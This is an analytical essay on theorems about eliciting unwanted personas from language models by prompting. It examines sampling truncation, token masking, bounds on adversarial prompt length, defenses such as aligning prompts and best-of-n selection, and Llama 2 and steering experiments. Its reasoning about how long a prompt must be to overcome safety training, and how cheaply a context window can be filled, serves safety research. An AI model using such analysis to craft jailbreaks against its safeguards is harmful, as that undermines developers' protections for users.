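Developers also cut off unlikely tokens on purpose, because a long tail of poor choices can spoil a text. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists top-k and nucleus sampling among the frequently used methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. Both methods give every other token a probability of exactly zero and scale up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), it is still widely used even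 though it tends to produce repetitive text.

The table shows nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 for an imaginary model with a four-word vocabulary, once after a polite letter and once after a transcript of a quarrel.

| Next word | After the letter: softmax | After the letter: nucleus | After the quarrel: softmax | After the quarrel: nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 60% | 63% | 2% | 0 |
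| thanks | 35% | 37% | 3% | 0 |
| you | 4.9% | 0 | 35% | 37% |
| idiot | 0.1% | 0 | 60% | 63% |

The sampler can never produce the insult after the letter, but after the quarrel it produces the insult with a higher probability than the model assigns. The sampler applies the cutoff separately to each distribution, so a zero after one prompt doesn't imply a zero after another. The cutoff also doesn't apply to the prompt itself, so an attacker can type words that the sampler would have cut, and the model will process them like any others.

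A tester who tries only polite queries on this model will measure an elicitation probability of exactly zero for a behavior that other prompts can elicit. The condition in the abstract, taken literally, fails for those queries, but the conclusion about prompts still holds.

Wolf and colleagues remark that the prompts from Theorem 1 also work under greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, because they make the whole model converge to the unwanted character. This is convincing when that character's most probable words are the bad ones. The toy character that is rude nine times in ten, for example, would be rude every time under greedy decoding. But the remark does not follow from the theorem in every case, because the theorem only guarantees an average score over all replies. Suppose P− writes a polite word with probability 0.4 and each of ten insults with probability 0.06. Its expected score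 is −0.2, which meets the theorem's condition for γ = −0.2. Greedy decoding would still choose the polite word every time and score +1, however closely the model had converged to P−.

Truncation can also give a behavior zero probability under every prompt. Du and colleagues describe a model that starts with "a". After an "a", it writes another "a" with probability 0.7, a "b" with probability 0.2 and the end-of-text marker with probability 0.1. After a "b", it writes another "b" with probability 0.9 and the end-of-text marker with probability 0.1. With ordinary sampling, every text eventually ends. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, so it always follows "a" with "a" and "b" with "b", and no prompt can make it stop.

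### Tokens that can never rank first

Some real output layers have the same effect. The layer stores a weight vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's final internal vector, sometimes plus a constant. Suppose there are no constants and the weight vector of token C lies halfway between those of A and B. C's logit is then always the average of the other two, so after any prompt A or B is at least as probable as C, and C's probability never exceeds one third.

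*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) gives the general result that if a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the vocabulary (the smallest convex shape containing all the tokens' weight vectors), some other token outranks it in every context. Demeter and colleagues trained small language models and used an approximate test to sort words into those that seemed to lie inside the hull and the rest. They found the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged the top 500 in each group. In a model with 50-dimensional vectors, the averages were 0.004% for the inside words and 44.3% for the others. The relative gap was much smaller in a stronger design that combines several softmax functions, with averages of 40.0% and 97.3% at 200 dimensions. In both designs, the inside words reached higher probabilities as the number of dimensions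 rose.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 published models for tokens that can never rank first, using an exact method where a faster search was inconclusive. Thirteen models, all translation systems, had such tokens. The seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had none. Nearly all the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, and the translation models had other ways to spell those words.

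A low number of dimensions does not by itself prevent any token from ranking first. Even in two dimensions, any number of points can be placed on a circle, and each is then a corner of the convex hull. This fits the argument in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) that the narrowness of the output layer does not restrict which tokens can rank first. Whether a particular model has tokens that can never rank first depends on the weight vectors that training produced. A user may be able to identify these tokens from the model's outputs, without access to its weights, using a method described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

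The weights can also change after training, since many users run models in a quantized form, with each weight rounded to a few bits to save memory. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that this changes which tokens a model could ever produce, and identifies "silenced" tokens in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B at 8 bits. The practical loss seems slight, because the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, never used a silenced token in Wikipedia articles from 34 languages. However, most of the silenced Thai tokens and all the Arabic ones did appear as letter sequences inside longer words.

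With finite logits, softmax gives every token a positive probability after every prompt, even a token that can never rank first. Such a token will occasionally appear in ordinary sampling but never under greedy decoding. A behavior that consisted of writing this token would always have a probability above zero, yet it would not be promptable, because no prompt could make it likely. Some published models have such tokens, whereas the counterexamples to the first abstract are invented. Few behaviors depend on a single token, however.

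Grivas and colleagues caution that a token can be hard to produce even when the output layer allows it to rank first, because the internal vector this requires may be hard for the rest of the network to compute. Their test examines only the output layer, but a prompt affects the output through every layer.

### Sparse output functions and masks

Some alternatives to softmax can give exact zeros. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold set so that the results add up to 1. For logits of 1, 0.5 and −1, the threshold is 0.25 and the probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0, whereas softmax would give 57%, 35% and 8%. The entmax family includes both softmax and sparsemax, and the functions between them cut off less of the tail than sparsemax does. Du and colleagues point out that their proof relies on softmax probabilities always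 being positive, so it does not apply to models with sparse outputs.

These zeros depend on the gaps between logits, so another prompt can undo them, as with truncation. Unlike truncation, they are part of the model's own distribution. If any token in a string has zero probability given the tokens before it, the whole string has zero probability, and Bayes' rule cannot condition on it because that would require dividing by zero. A user can still type the string, and the network will compute a next token, but the model can no longer be described as a mixture that updates on its prompt.

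Masking a token is the simplest way to give it zero probability after every prompt. Before the softmax, a program sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities exactly zero because e to the power of minus infinity is zero. If the same tokens are forbidden for all prompts, no prompt can elicit them. Some masks vary with the text so far. A mask that enforces a file format, for example, may forbid a closing bracket in one place and allow it in another, so the bracket is guaranteed zero probability only where the format forbids it.

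Even a fixed mask blocks only tokens, and few behaviors depend on particular ones. If a developer masks the token for an insult, the model can spell the insult from shorter pieces, misspell it or choose a different one. To prevent all insults, the mask would have to block every insulting string. That is feasible when few outputs are permitted. A model that can reply only "yes" or "no" cannot write a paragraph of abuse, whatever the prompt, although it can still give a harmful "yes". For an assistant that writes freely, nobody can list all the strings to block.

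### "Not removed altogether"

Wolf and colleagues warn about a process that weakens a behavior but "does not remove it altogether." If this warning is about the probabilities of strings, it applies to every method that only trains a softmax model, however well the method works, because fine-tuning changes logits by finite amounts and so cannot reduce any string's probability to zero.

The condition doesn't distinguish between behaviors either. Before any truncation, Gemma 2's floor applies equally to a thank-you note and to a hundred random tokens. An untrained softmax network with random weights also gives every string a positive probability, although it contains nothing like a character that a prompt could bring out.

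A behavior that appears in half of all replies has not been "removed altogether", and neither has one that would appear once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ replies. If the phrase refers to the probability of strings, it doesn't distinguish a well-suppressed behavior from a common one. If it refers to the weight of a persistent character, the size of that weight does distinguish them, because it determines how much evidence a prompt must supply. Positive string probabilities alone do not guarantee that such a character has positive weight.

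## How the required prompt grows as the weight shrinks

The smaller the weight α of an unwanted character, the more evidence a prompt must supply. Theorem 1 gives the corresponding prompt length in sentences as (1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4). The table applies this formula to three weights, with ε at 0.1.

| Weight α | Evidence needed (nats) | Sentences at β = 5 | Sentences at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
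| 10⁻⁹ | 24.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 234 | 47 | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 23,030 | 4,600 | 1,150 |

The last weight is 10⁹⁹⁹¹ times smaller than the first, but its prompt is only about 940 times as long, because the length depends on the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering the weight tenfold adds 2.3 nats, which is less than half a sentence at β = 5. Training would have to square the weight, for example from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰, to double the length of a long prompt. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 4.6 nats, or about one sentence.

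### Selecting replies and adding an aligning prompt

A developer can also defend a model without changing its parameters, by sampling n replies, scoring them with a reward function and showing the user only the best. In Theorem 4, Wolf and colleagues state that this lengthens the guaranteed prompt by ln(n)/β sentences. They argue that a bad reply gets through only if all n replies come from P−, which happens with probability wⁿ if P− has a current weight of w. The remaining share of P+ therefore has to be about n times smaller than with a single reply. Keeping the best of 100 replies adds 4.6 nats, or 0.9 of a sentence at β = 5. Keeping the best of a million adds 2.8 sentences, but the developer has to generate a million replies.

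The proof treats every reply from P− as bad, which the conditions of Theorem 1 do not guarantee. The toy character, for example, is rude only nine times in ten. Even if a prompt made the model behave entirely like this character, the chance that 100 replies are all rude would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the user would almost always see at least one polite reply. Theorem 4 therefore needs a stronger premise, that P− misbehaves nearly every time. For a character that does, the extra prompt length of ln(n)/β is correct.

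The other common defense is an aligning prompt, a passage of well-behaved text that the developer puts in front of whatever the user types. It supplies evidence for P+, which the attacker has to cancel. Theorem 2 adds three terms to the length for an aligning prompt of m sentences:

(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that one sentence from P+ gives for P+, σ measures how much that evidence varies, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Wolf and colleagues estimated β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50 for one behavior. With those figures and δ = 0.1, an aligning prompt of ten sentences adds about 20 sentences to the guaranteed length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies also count as evidence for P+, so under Theorem 3 the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them too.

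### A bound that does not need β

All of these formulas divide by β, so they give no useful length when the evidence per sentence is close to zero. One can bound the length without β. Wolf and colleagues do not state such a bound, and the derivation here combines their mixture assumption with a standard inequality:

1. Because P = αP− + (1−α)P+, the whole model gives every text at least α times the probability that P− gives it. The log ratio ln(P−(s)/P(s)) is therefore at most ln 1/α for any text s, however long.
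2. The average of this log ratio over texts from P− equals the sum, sentence by sentence, of the average divergences of the model from P−. So these divergences add up to at most ln 1/α, whether the text has ten sentences or ten million.
3. Over n sentences, the average divergence is at most ln(1/α)/n. Somewhere among them, after some text that P− could write, the divergence for the next sentence is no larger than that.
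4. Pinsker's inequality says that if the divergence between two distributions is D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). Since scores run from −1 to +1, the two expected scores differ by at most twice that, or √(2D).
5. Setting √(2 ln(1/α)/n) equal to ε and solving for n gives the bound:

number of sentences = 2 (ln 1/α) / ε²

For α = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about 4,100 sentences, roughly the length of a novel. For ε = 0.5, it gives 166. The length still grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, but it now grows much faster as ε shrinks, because the formula contains 1/ε² where Theorem 1 has ln 1/ε.

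The limit on total divergence in the second step comes from the theory of sequence prediction. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* studies a predictor that averages over many candidate sources without knowing which one is producing the data. Hutter proves that the predictor's divergences from the true source total at most ln 1/w, where w is its initial weight on that source, and credits an earlier proof to Ray Solomonoff (1978). He saw this as a favorable result because such a predictor learns any source on its list. In an elicitation theorem, the language model is the predictor and an attacker supplies text as if P− were the true source.

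The same reasoning gives a shorter prompt for a character that recites one fixed script. The model gives the script a probability of at least α. Each token that the model gives a probability of one half or less at least halves the probability of the script so far, so the script can contain at most log₂(1/α) such tokens. That is 29 tokens for a weight of 10⁻⁹ and about 33,200 for 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives an argument that bounds of this kind are sharp. If every binary sequence of length n is an equally likely candidate, then any deterministic predictor gets all n symbols wrong on one of them, and n is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. The character that writes one particular run of 100 coin tosses is such a case, so its prompt has to contain nearly the whole run.

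*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that results of this type extend from the next symbol to several steps ahead. For a prompt meant to produce a 20-sentence reply, one can treat each block of 20 sentences as a single unit. The total divergence is still at most ln 1/α, so the number of blocks stays at about 4,100 and the prompt becomes 20 times as long.

The bound does not require the model to be an exact mixture, because steps three to five use only the total divergence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a paper on learned predictors, states the corresponding inequalities between total error and total divergence for a general predictor. If a model's divergence from a badly behaved writer totals at most C nats along that writer's text, a prompt of about 2C/ε² sentences is enough. The imagined model with a fixed one-in-a-billion chance of rudeness does not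 meet this condition, because its divergence from a writer who is always rude grows by 20.7 nats with every sentence.

### What happens when the evidence fades

The bound changes how to read the appendix in which Wolf and colleagues assume that later sentences provide less evidence. There the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks as β/n^η, with η between 0 and 1, and the prompt length grows roughly as (log(1/α))^(1/(1−η)). For η = 0.5, doubling log(1/α) makes the prompt about four times as long. The table adds up the evidence sentence by sentence for β = 5 and ε = 0.1.

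| Weight α | Constant evidence | η = 0.5 | η = 0.9 | Bound without β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 10 | 36 | 4,100 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 47 | 580 | 32 million | 46,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 4,600 | 5.3 million | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 million |

Theorem 1's method gives the shorter prompt for the larger weights or the slower fading. In the bottom right of the table, the bound without β gives a far shorter prompt, so an attacker needs far fewer than the 32 million sentences in the second row.

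The two methods differ because Theorem 1 depends on the weight shifting to P−. Weak evidence delays that shift, but evidence for P− over P+ can be weak only if P+ gives the sentences of P− almost the same probabilities as P− does. P+ then predicts like P−, so it doesn't matter which has more weight. In the earlier example, no text could favor the one-in-a-billion character by more than 15 nats, so Theorem 1 fails. The behavior would still be promptable, because after enough text from P− the rest of the mixture would produce the same kind of sentence. For example, the rest of the mixture could be an otherwise polite writer who continues any abusive page in the style of that page.

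Evidence can therefore be scarce only where the good character has also started to behave badly. By Pinsker's inequality, if the expected scores of P− and P+ differ by g, the divergence between them is at least g²/2. Characters that always score −0.8 and +0.8 must differ by at least 1.28 nats per sentence. For a weight of one in a billion, Theorem 1 then guarantees a prompt of about 19 sentences.

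This makes the evidence condition unnecessary for showing that a prompt exists, though that condition greatly affects the prompt's length. P− must still have positive weight and behave badly after its own text, which can now be as long as 4,100 sentences rather than five.

### Bounds from below

Every prompt length given so far is an upper bound, so shorter prompts may work. A developer who claims that a behavior is suppressed needs a lower bound, which would rule out all prompts below some length.

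Wolf and colleagues write that a better aligned model requires a longer prompt, so that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory". But their theorem shows only that the length guaranteed to be sufficient grows, and a shorter prompt may also work. For example, a character with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ might open every text with a password of 1,900 random tokens and afterwards differ from the rest of the model by 5 nats per sentence. With β = 5, Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt of 4,600 sentences. In a vocabulary of 256,000, however, random tokens carry at least 12.4 nats each on average, so the password alone supplies more than the roughly 23,000 nats needed to offset the character's small weight.

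The probability floor does give a bound from below on the prompt that makes a given character dominant. The current weight after a prompt s is αP−(s)/P(s). The numerator is at most α, because no probability exceeds 1. If the prompt has n tokens, the denominator is at least the floor raised to the power n. So the current weight is at most α divided by floorⁿ, and reaching one half takes at least this many tokens:

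ln(1/(2α)) / ln(1/floor)

For Gemma 2, whose floor is about 72 nats below certainty, this lower bound is one token for a weight of 10⁻⁹, four for 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 318 for 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For the last weight, the true minimum could be anywhere from 318 tokens to the 4,600 sentences given by Theorem 1 (at β = 5). If a sentence has 20 tokens, the upper bound is several hundred times the lower one.

Even a strong bound of this kind would cover only one character, and the behavior might come from P+ or another part of the mixture. One can instead try to bound the behavior directly. Let q be the chance that the model, without a prompt, produces a bad sentence starting right after the nth token. By the same division, the chance of a bad sentence after any prompt of n tokens is at most q/floorⁿ. For this bound to rule out every 1,000-token prompt that would raise Gemma 2's chance to one half, q would have to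 be below about 10⁻³¹⁴⁶⁶.

No softmax model can meet this requirement if the behavior can be expressed briefly. A bad sentence of five tokens has a probability of at least floor⁵ after any text, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ in Gemma 2, so q is at least that large. The formula then gives a minimum prompt length of at most five tokens. In general, we can never use the floor to prove that a prompt must be longer than the shortest bad sentence. A useful lower bound would require a limit on how much real prompts can change the network's output, and elicitation theorems do not provide one.

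### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues compared their formula with the behavior of the 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat. As a stand-in for P−, they used a copy fine-tuned on statements that show the undesired side of a trait. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. They report results for agreeableness and for opposition to immigration.

They first estimated β by treating the unmodified chat model as P+. They used the stand-in to write prompts of various lengths, sampled 64 continuations of eight tokens each, and averaged the log ratios. The divergence stayed above about 20 nats for agreeableness and was about half as large for opposition to immigration. Eight tokens are often only part of a sentence, so a whole sentence may carry more evidence.

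They then measured how fast the chat model converged to a stand-in as it read more of the stand-in's text. They estimated ln 1/α from the initial divergence and β from its decline per sentence. The ranges given earlier, 18 to 30 nats for ln 1/α and 5 to 20 for β, come from these experiments. For agreeableness, the ratio of ln 1/α to β was three, which predicts that the model's behavior should change after about three sentences. To check, they used the stand-in to write ten prompts, sampled 32 replies after each sentence and classified the replies by hand. The share of good replies fell along a reversed S-curve at a prompt length similar to the predicted one. Adding the default aligning prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence.

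The turning point was observed directly, but the estimate of α behind the prediction is doubtful. If the divergence starts at 24 nats and falls by 8 with each sentence (round figures within the suggested ranges), the successive divergences are 24, 16 and 8, which total 48 nats. A model that contained the stand-in at weight α could diverge from it by at most ln 1/α in total, so α could be at most e⁻⁴⁸, whereas an estimate from the starting divergence alone would be e⁻²⁴. Wolf and colleagues caution that the curve they fitted is an upper bound and may not be tight.

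The format of the text also mattered. For the first measurement, they trained the stand-in on statements separated by line breaks, because the chat model resisted that text and could therefore serve as P+. For the second, they separated the statements with the markers that Llama 2 uses for the beginning and end of a user's instruction, because that text misaligned the model. The three-sentence result thus applies to prompts that imitate a series of finished user turns.

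With line breaks, the divergence stayed high. At 20 nats per sentence it would total 200 nats after ten sentences, so if the chat model contained that stand-in at all, its weight could be at most about 10⁻⁸⁷. The two stand-ins learned from the same statements, but their weights in the chat model seem to differ enormously. The value of α for "disagreeableness" may therefore depend on how the statements are written.

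Wolf and colleagues also ran the experiment on the base model, Llama 2 13B before its training as an assistant. Some bad replies appeared after a single sentence, and the change was more gradual. They estimated β at 1 to 2 nats, about a fifth of the value for the chat model, and conjectured that safety training lowers α but raises β. This is plausible because the rarer rude sentences are under P+, the more strongly each one counts as evidence against P+. If the toy P+ produced a rude sentence once in 100 sentences instead of once in ten, each rude sentence would provide 4.5 nats of evidence instead of 2.2.

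If the conjecture is right, safety training could make the necessary prompt shorter. With invented weights, a base model with α = 10⁻³ and β = 1.5 needs about seven sentences for ε = 0.1, while a chat model with α = 10⁻⁹ and β = 7.5 needs between three and four. However, the base model's text had line breaks and the chat model's had instruction markers, so the format may account for part of the fivefold difference in β.

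### Newer measurements of starting weight and evidence

Later experiments separate a behavior's starting weight from how strongly each example counts by fitting a curve to the model's behavior as the number of examples in the prompt grows. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a curve from Bayes' rule, with separate parameters for the starting weights of different tasks and for the strength of each example. They fitted it to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had lower starting weights on unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples the fitted weight of those behaviors still approached its maximum. Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning reduces the starting weight of harmful behavior but leaves intact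 the model's ability to learn it from examples.

This supports the first half of the conjecture by Wolf and colleagues but provides no evidence for the second. The fit deserves some caution, because three curves not based on Bayes' rule matched the data about equally well. Their average normalized errors were between 0.160 and 0.168, compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian curve. For this reason, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

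They also trained small models on synthetic text from five known sources, which let them check the fitted weights against the true ones. Fine-tuning on one source abruptly shifted the starting weight to that source once training passed a threshold, and larger models needed more training to reach it. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed the probabilities that the models gave to examples from every source, including the preferred one. So whether training affects only α may depend on the method and the amount of training.

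*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) suggests another explanation for the chat model's high β. It reports experiments on small transformers post-trained on tasks in which some sequences followed a rule, with the training data and the training objective varied separately. The data determined the starting weight. Rewarding the probability placed on the right answer did not change the starting weight but multiplied the scale of the log odds by eight to ten. After correcting for that scale, the response to evidence was unchanged when the training data still contained rule sequences. If safety training has a similar effect on a chat model, the deficit and the evidence per sentence would both look several times larger. Their ratio, which determines the turning point, would stay the same, so a fivefold rise in β would not shorten the prompt.

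In large models the separation is less clean. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts was written by AI and asked them to judge individual texts. For an ideal reasoner, the stated share shifts every judgment by the same number of nats. Base models shifted in the right direction, but by 6% to 51% of the correct amount. Post-trained models in five of six families shifted too far, and by different amounts for different texts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a law that multiplies the starting log odds by a factor, which varies with the model and the subject, and then adds the new evidence. The formula of Theorem 1 assumes that this factor is exactly 1. If it were 1.5 (an invented value), a deficit of 20.7 nats would act like one of 31.

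A strong response to evidence does not show good judgment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 short pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis and measured how far each model moved from its starting belief. The most responsive model, the version of Qwen3 that does not reason at length before answering, also made the least accurate forecasts. The evidence per sentence in the elicitation formula is likewise a property of the model, and it can be larger than the text justifies.

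Bigelow and colleagues give the most direct estimate of when a behavior turns. In their fitted equation the evidence grows as a power of the number of examples, as it does in the appendix on fading evidence. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona and the model's default behavior are equally likely:

N* = (deficit / γ)^(1/(1−η))

In this formula, γ is the strength of the evidence (unrelated to the score γ in Theorem 1) and η is the rate at which it fades. The predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. When η = 0.5, doubling the deficit quadruples the number of examples needed, so fading makes a low starting weight considerably more protective than the table for Theorem 1 suggests.

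Bigelow and colleagues also changed the deficit directly by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs. Within a limited range of strengths, steering shifted the log odds by an amount that did not depend on the prompt, and steering against a persona increased the number of examples needed to reach the crossover. With many examples in the prompt, the persona's behavior was close to its maximum at every strength they tested. In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues name steering as a possible remedy for the weakness of frozen models.

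These estimates come from mostly small models released in 2023 and 2024, and from personas that answer yes-or-no questions. The weights and the evidence per example don't apply to a current assistant, whose developers may also have trained it on long hostile prompts. The form of the equation is more likely to apply. Where it does, an attacker can offset any fixed reduction in starting weight by adding examples, provided they fit in the prompt.

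## What a finite context window changes

A context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and reply together, that a model can process at once. The theorems described so far put no limit on the length of a text. In a footnote, Wolf and colleagues explain that they use the set of all strings to simplify notation, and that one can replace it with the set of strings that fit in the context window. That replacement changes what the premise "α is above zero" means. They do not work out the consequences, and the derivations here combine their mixture formula with elementary algebra.

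### The largest weight a character can have

Take any language model P and any imagined character P−. The model contains the character at weight α if something legitimate is left after subtracting the character's share. The remainder is P+ = (P − αP−)/(1−α), and it is a proper probability distribution as long as it gives no string a negative probability. That requires αP−(s) to be no larger than P(s) for every string s, so the limit on the weight is:

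largest α = the minimum of P(s)/P−(s) over all strings s that P− can write

A finite window admits a finite number of strings, and softmax gives each of them a positive probability, so the smallest of these probabilities is also positive. Every imaginable character is therefore "present" in every softmax model with a finite window, even an untrained one. A character who writes only Latin hymns has a positive weight, and so does one who confesses to a murder in every sentence.

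When texts have a maximum length, positive string probabilities guarantee a positive weight. Without a maximum, the weight can be zero because the ratio P(s)/P−(s) can approach zero as s grows. Lindley's scientist, who is certain that a coin is fair, gives a character who always writes "heads" a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ over ten tosses and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ over a hundred. Over an unlimited series the weight is exactly zero, although every finite run of heads has a positive probability.

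A longer window can lower the largest weight but cannot raise it. The ratio for a short text is the average of the ratios for its continuations, weighted by how likely each one is under P−, so at least one continuation has a ratio no higher than the short text's. The probability floor limits how low the largest weight can go. With Gemma 2's floor and a window of a million tokens, every character's largest weight would be at least about 10⁻³¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

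### A model that ignores its prompt

Suppose a model's context window holds ten sentences, and each sentence it writes is bad with probability 0.2 and good otherwise, regardless of the preceding text. If bad sentences score −1 and good ones +1, the model's expected score per sentence is 0.6, whatever the prompt.

Now let P− be a character who writes only bad sentences. The model assigns probability 0.2¹⁰ to ten bad sentences in a row, and P− assigns them probability 1, so the largest weight P− can have is 0.2¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷. At that weight, P+ is a character who writes like the whole model but never writes ten bad sentences in a row. The table shows how both characters behave as the prompt fills with bad sentences.

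| Bad sentences in the prompt | Current weight of P− | Chance that P+ writes a bad sentence next | Chance for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 19.4% | 20% |
| 8 | 4% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 9 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

As the mixture picture requires, Bayes' rule raises the weight of P− fivefold with each bad sentence. But by the time P− has a noticeable weight, P+ has become correspondingly better behaved, and the two changes cancel.

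This model meets the conditions of Theorem 1. The weight is positive, P− scores −1 after every prompt, and each bad sentence provides more than ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of evidence for P−. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives (16.1 + 2.3 + 1.4)/1.61, or about 12 sentences, but the window has room for only nine and a reply. The theorem is true here if it is read as covering only prompts that fit in the window, but it then guarantees nothing about this model's behavior.

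A larger window would not help. If the window held N sentences, the starting deficit would be N × ln 5 nats, and the formula would require N + 2.3 sentences, which is always slightly more than the window can hold. By contrast, if a model really does contain an always-bad character at a weight of one in a billion, its largest weight for that character stays at or above 10⁻⁹ however long the window is. The deficit therefore never exceeds 20.7 nats, and a long enough window has room for the prompt.

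Once the window is finite, assuming α > 0 is no restriction, and the theorem's content lies in whether the evidence a prompt can supply before the window is full exceeds the deficit it has to overcome. Critics who say that the premises contain most of the conclusion are right about this comparison, but α > 0 plays no part in it. The deficit levels off as the window grows if the character persists, but keeps growing with the window if the "character" is only a run of independent accidents.

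### How small a weight defeats the guarantee

A million-token window holds 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. If each sentence supplies 20 nats, the window can supply a million nats, so Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt that fits until ln 1/α is near one million. The table gives the corresponding weights for three window sizes. The newsletter article *The Context Window* lists the first two sizes as those of GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 Turbo in 2023.

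| Window (tokens) | Sentences | Weight needed at β = 5 | Weight needed at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 102 | 10⁻²²² | 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ |
| 128,000 | 6,400 | 10⁻¹³⁸⁹⁷ | 10⁻⁵⁵⁵⁹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷⁴ | 10⁻⁴³⁴²⁹⁴ |

In a model with a million-token context window and a fixed one-in-a-billion chance of a rude sentence, an always-rude character can have a weight of at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Weights this small are easy to produce for behavior that does not persist, but much harder to imagine for a character learned from a real source. A forum that supplied one in every trillion training documents would start with a deficit of only 27.6 nats, which is within the range estimated for Llama 2. Safety training may add to the deficit, but it would have to multiply it by tens of thousands to produce a weight this small.

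If later sentences provide less evidence than earlier ones, the weight need not be nearly as small to defeat Theorem 1's guarantee. Suppose the evidence starts at 5 nats and fades with the square root of the sentence number (η = 0.5). All 50,000 sentences together then supply about 2,200 nats, so a weight of roughly 10⁻⁹⁷⁰ is enough. With η = 0.9 the total is only about 100 nats, but the bound that does not use β then gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, it guarantees a prompt that fits in the context window for any weight above about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Bigelow and colleagues found fading evidence in small models, so these less extreme figures may be more realistic.

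Below these thresholds, the theorem no longer guarantees a prompt that fits in the context window. A short one may still exist, as with the character who opens with a password, so the thresholds are not safety margins.

### The windows of current models

In late 2026, a context window of about a million tokens is standard among the leading developers. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship, with up to 922,000 for the prompt and up to 128,000 for the reply. Anthropic lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, with replies of up to 128,000. The best available figure for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, is second-hand. EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026) reports that a cloud provider's catalog lists the same size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026)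 lists a window of up to a million tokens for Google's smaller model, with replies of up to 64,000. AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists 1,048,576 tokens for the larger Gemini 4 Carbon.

Some developers claim context windows longer than the usual limit of a million tokens. According to an article that SoylentNews reposted in May 2026, the startup Subquadratic offers a window of 12 million tokens and plans one of 50 million. The article attributes the usual limit to the computation that attention requires, which quadruples when the input doubles. Meta claims a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but according to the newsletter article *The million token models*, independent tests suggest that the model's recall worsens beyond one million.

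Filling such a window is inexpensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so sending a prompt of the maximum length costs about $18. Sending it again from the cache costs less than $2.

A model may not make full use of so much text. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot". Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs even on simple tasks. On MRCR v2, a test of finding hidden information in a long text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Newer models don't always do better, since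 the later Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% in the article SoylentNews reposted, against 74.0% for GPT-5.5. All of these models have since been superseded.

These tests measure whether a model can find one passage among a million tokens, which the elicitation theorem doesn't require. An elicitation prompt of the kind in the proof repeats its evidence in every sentence, so the model can overlook much of the text and still be strongly affected. *The million token models* reports that most models begin to summarize worse at roughly 32,000 tokens. If only that many tokens of a full window had any effect, they would still supply 32,000 nats at 20 nats a sentence, about a thousand times the deficits estimated for Llama 2.

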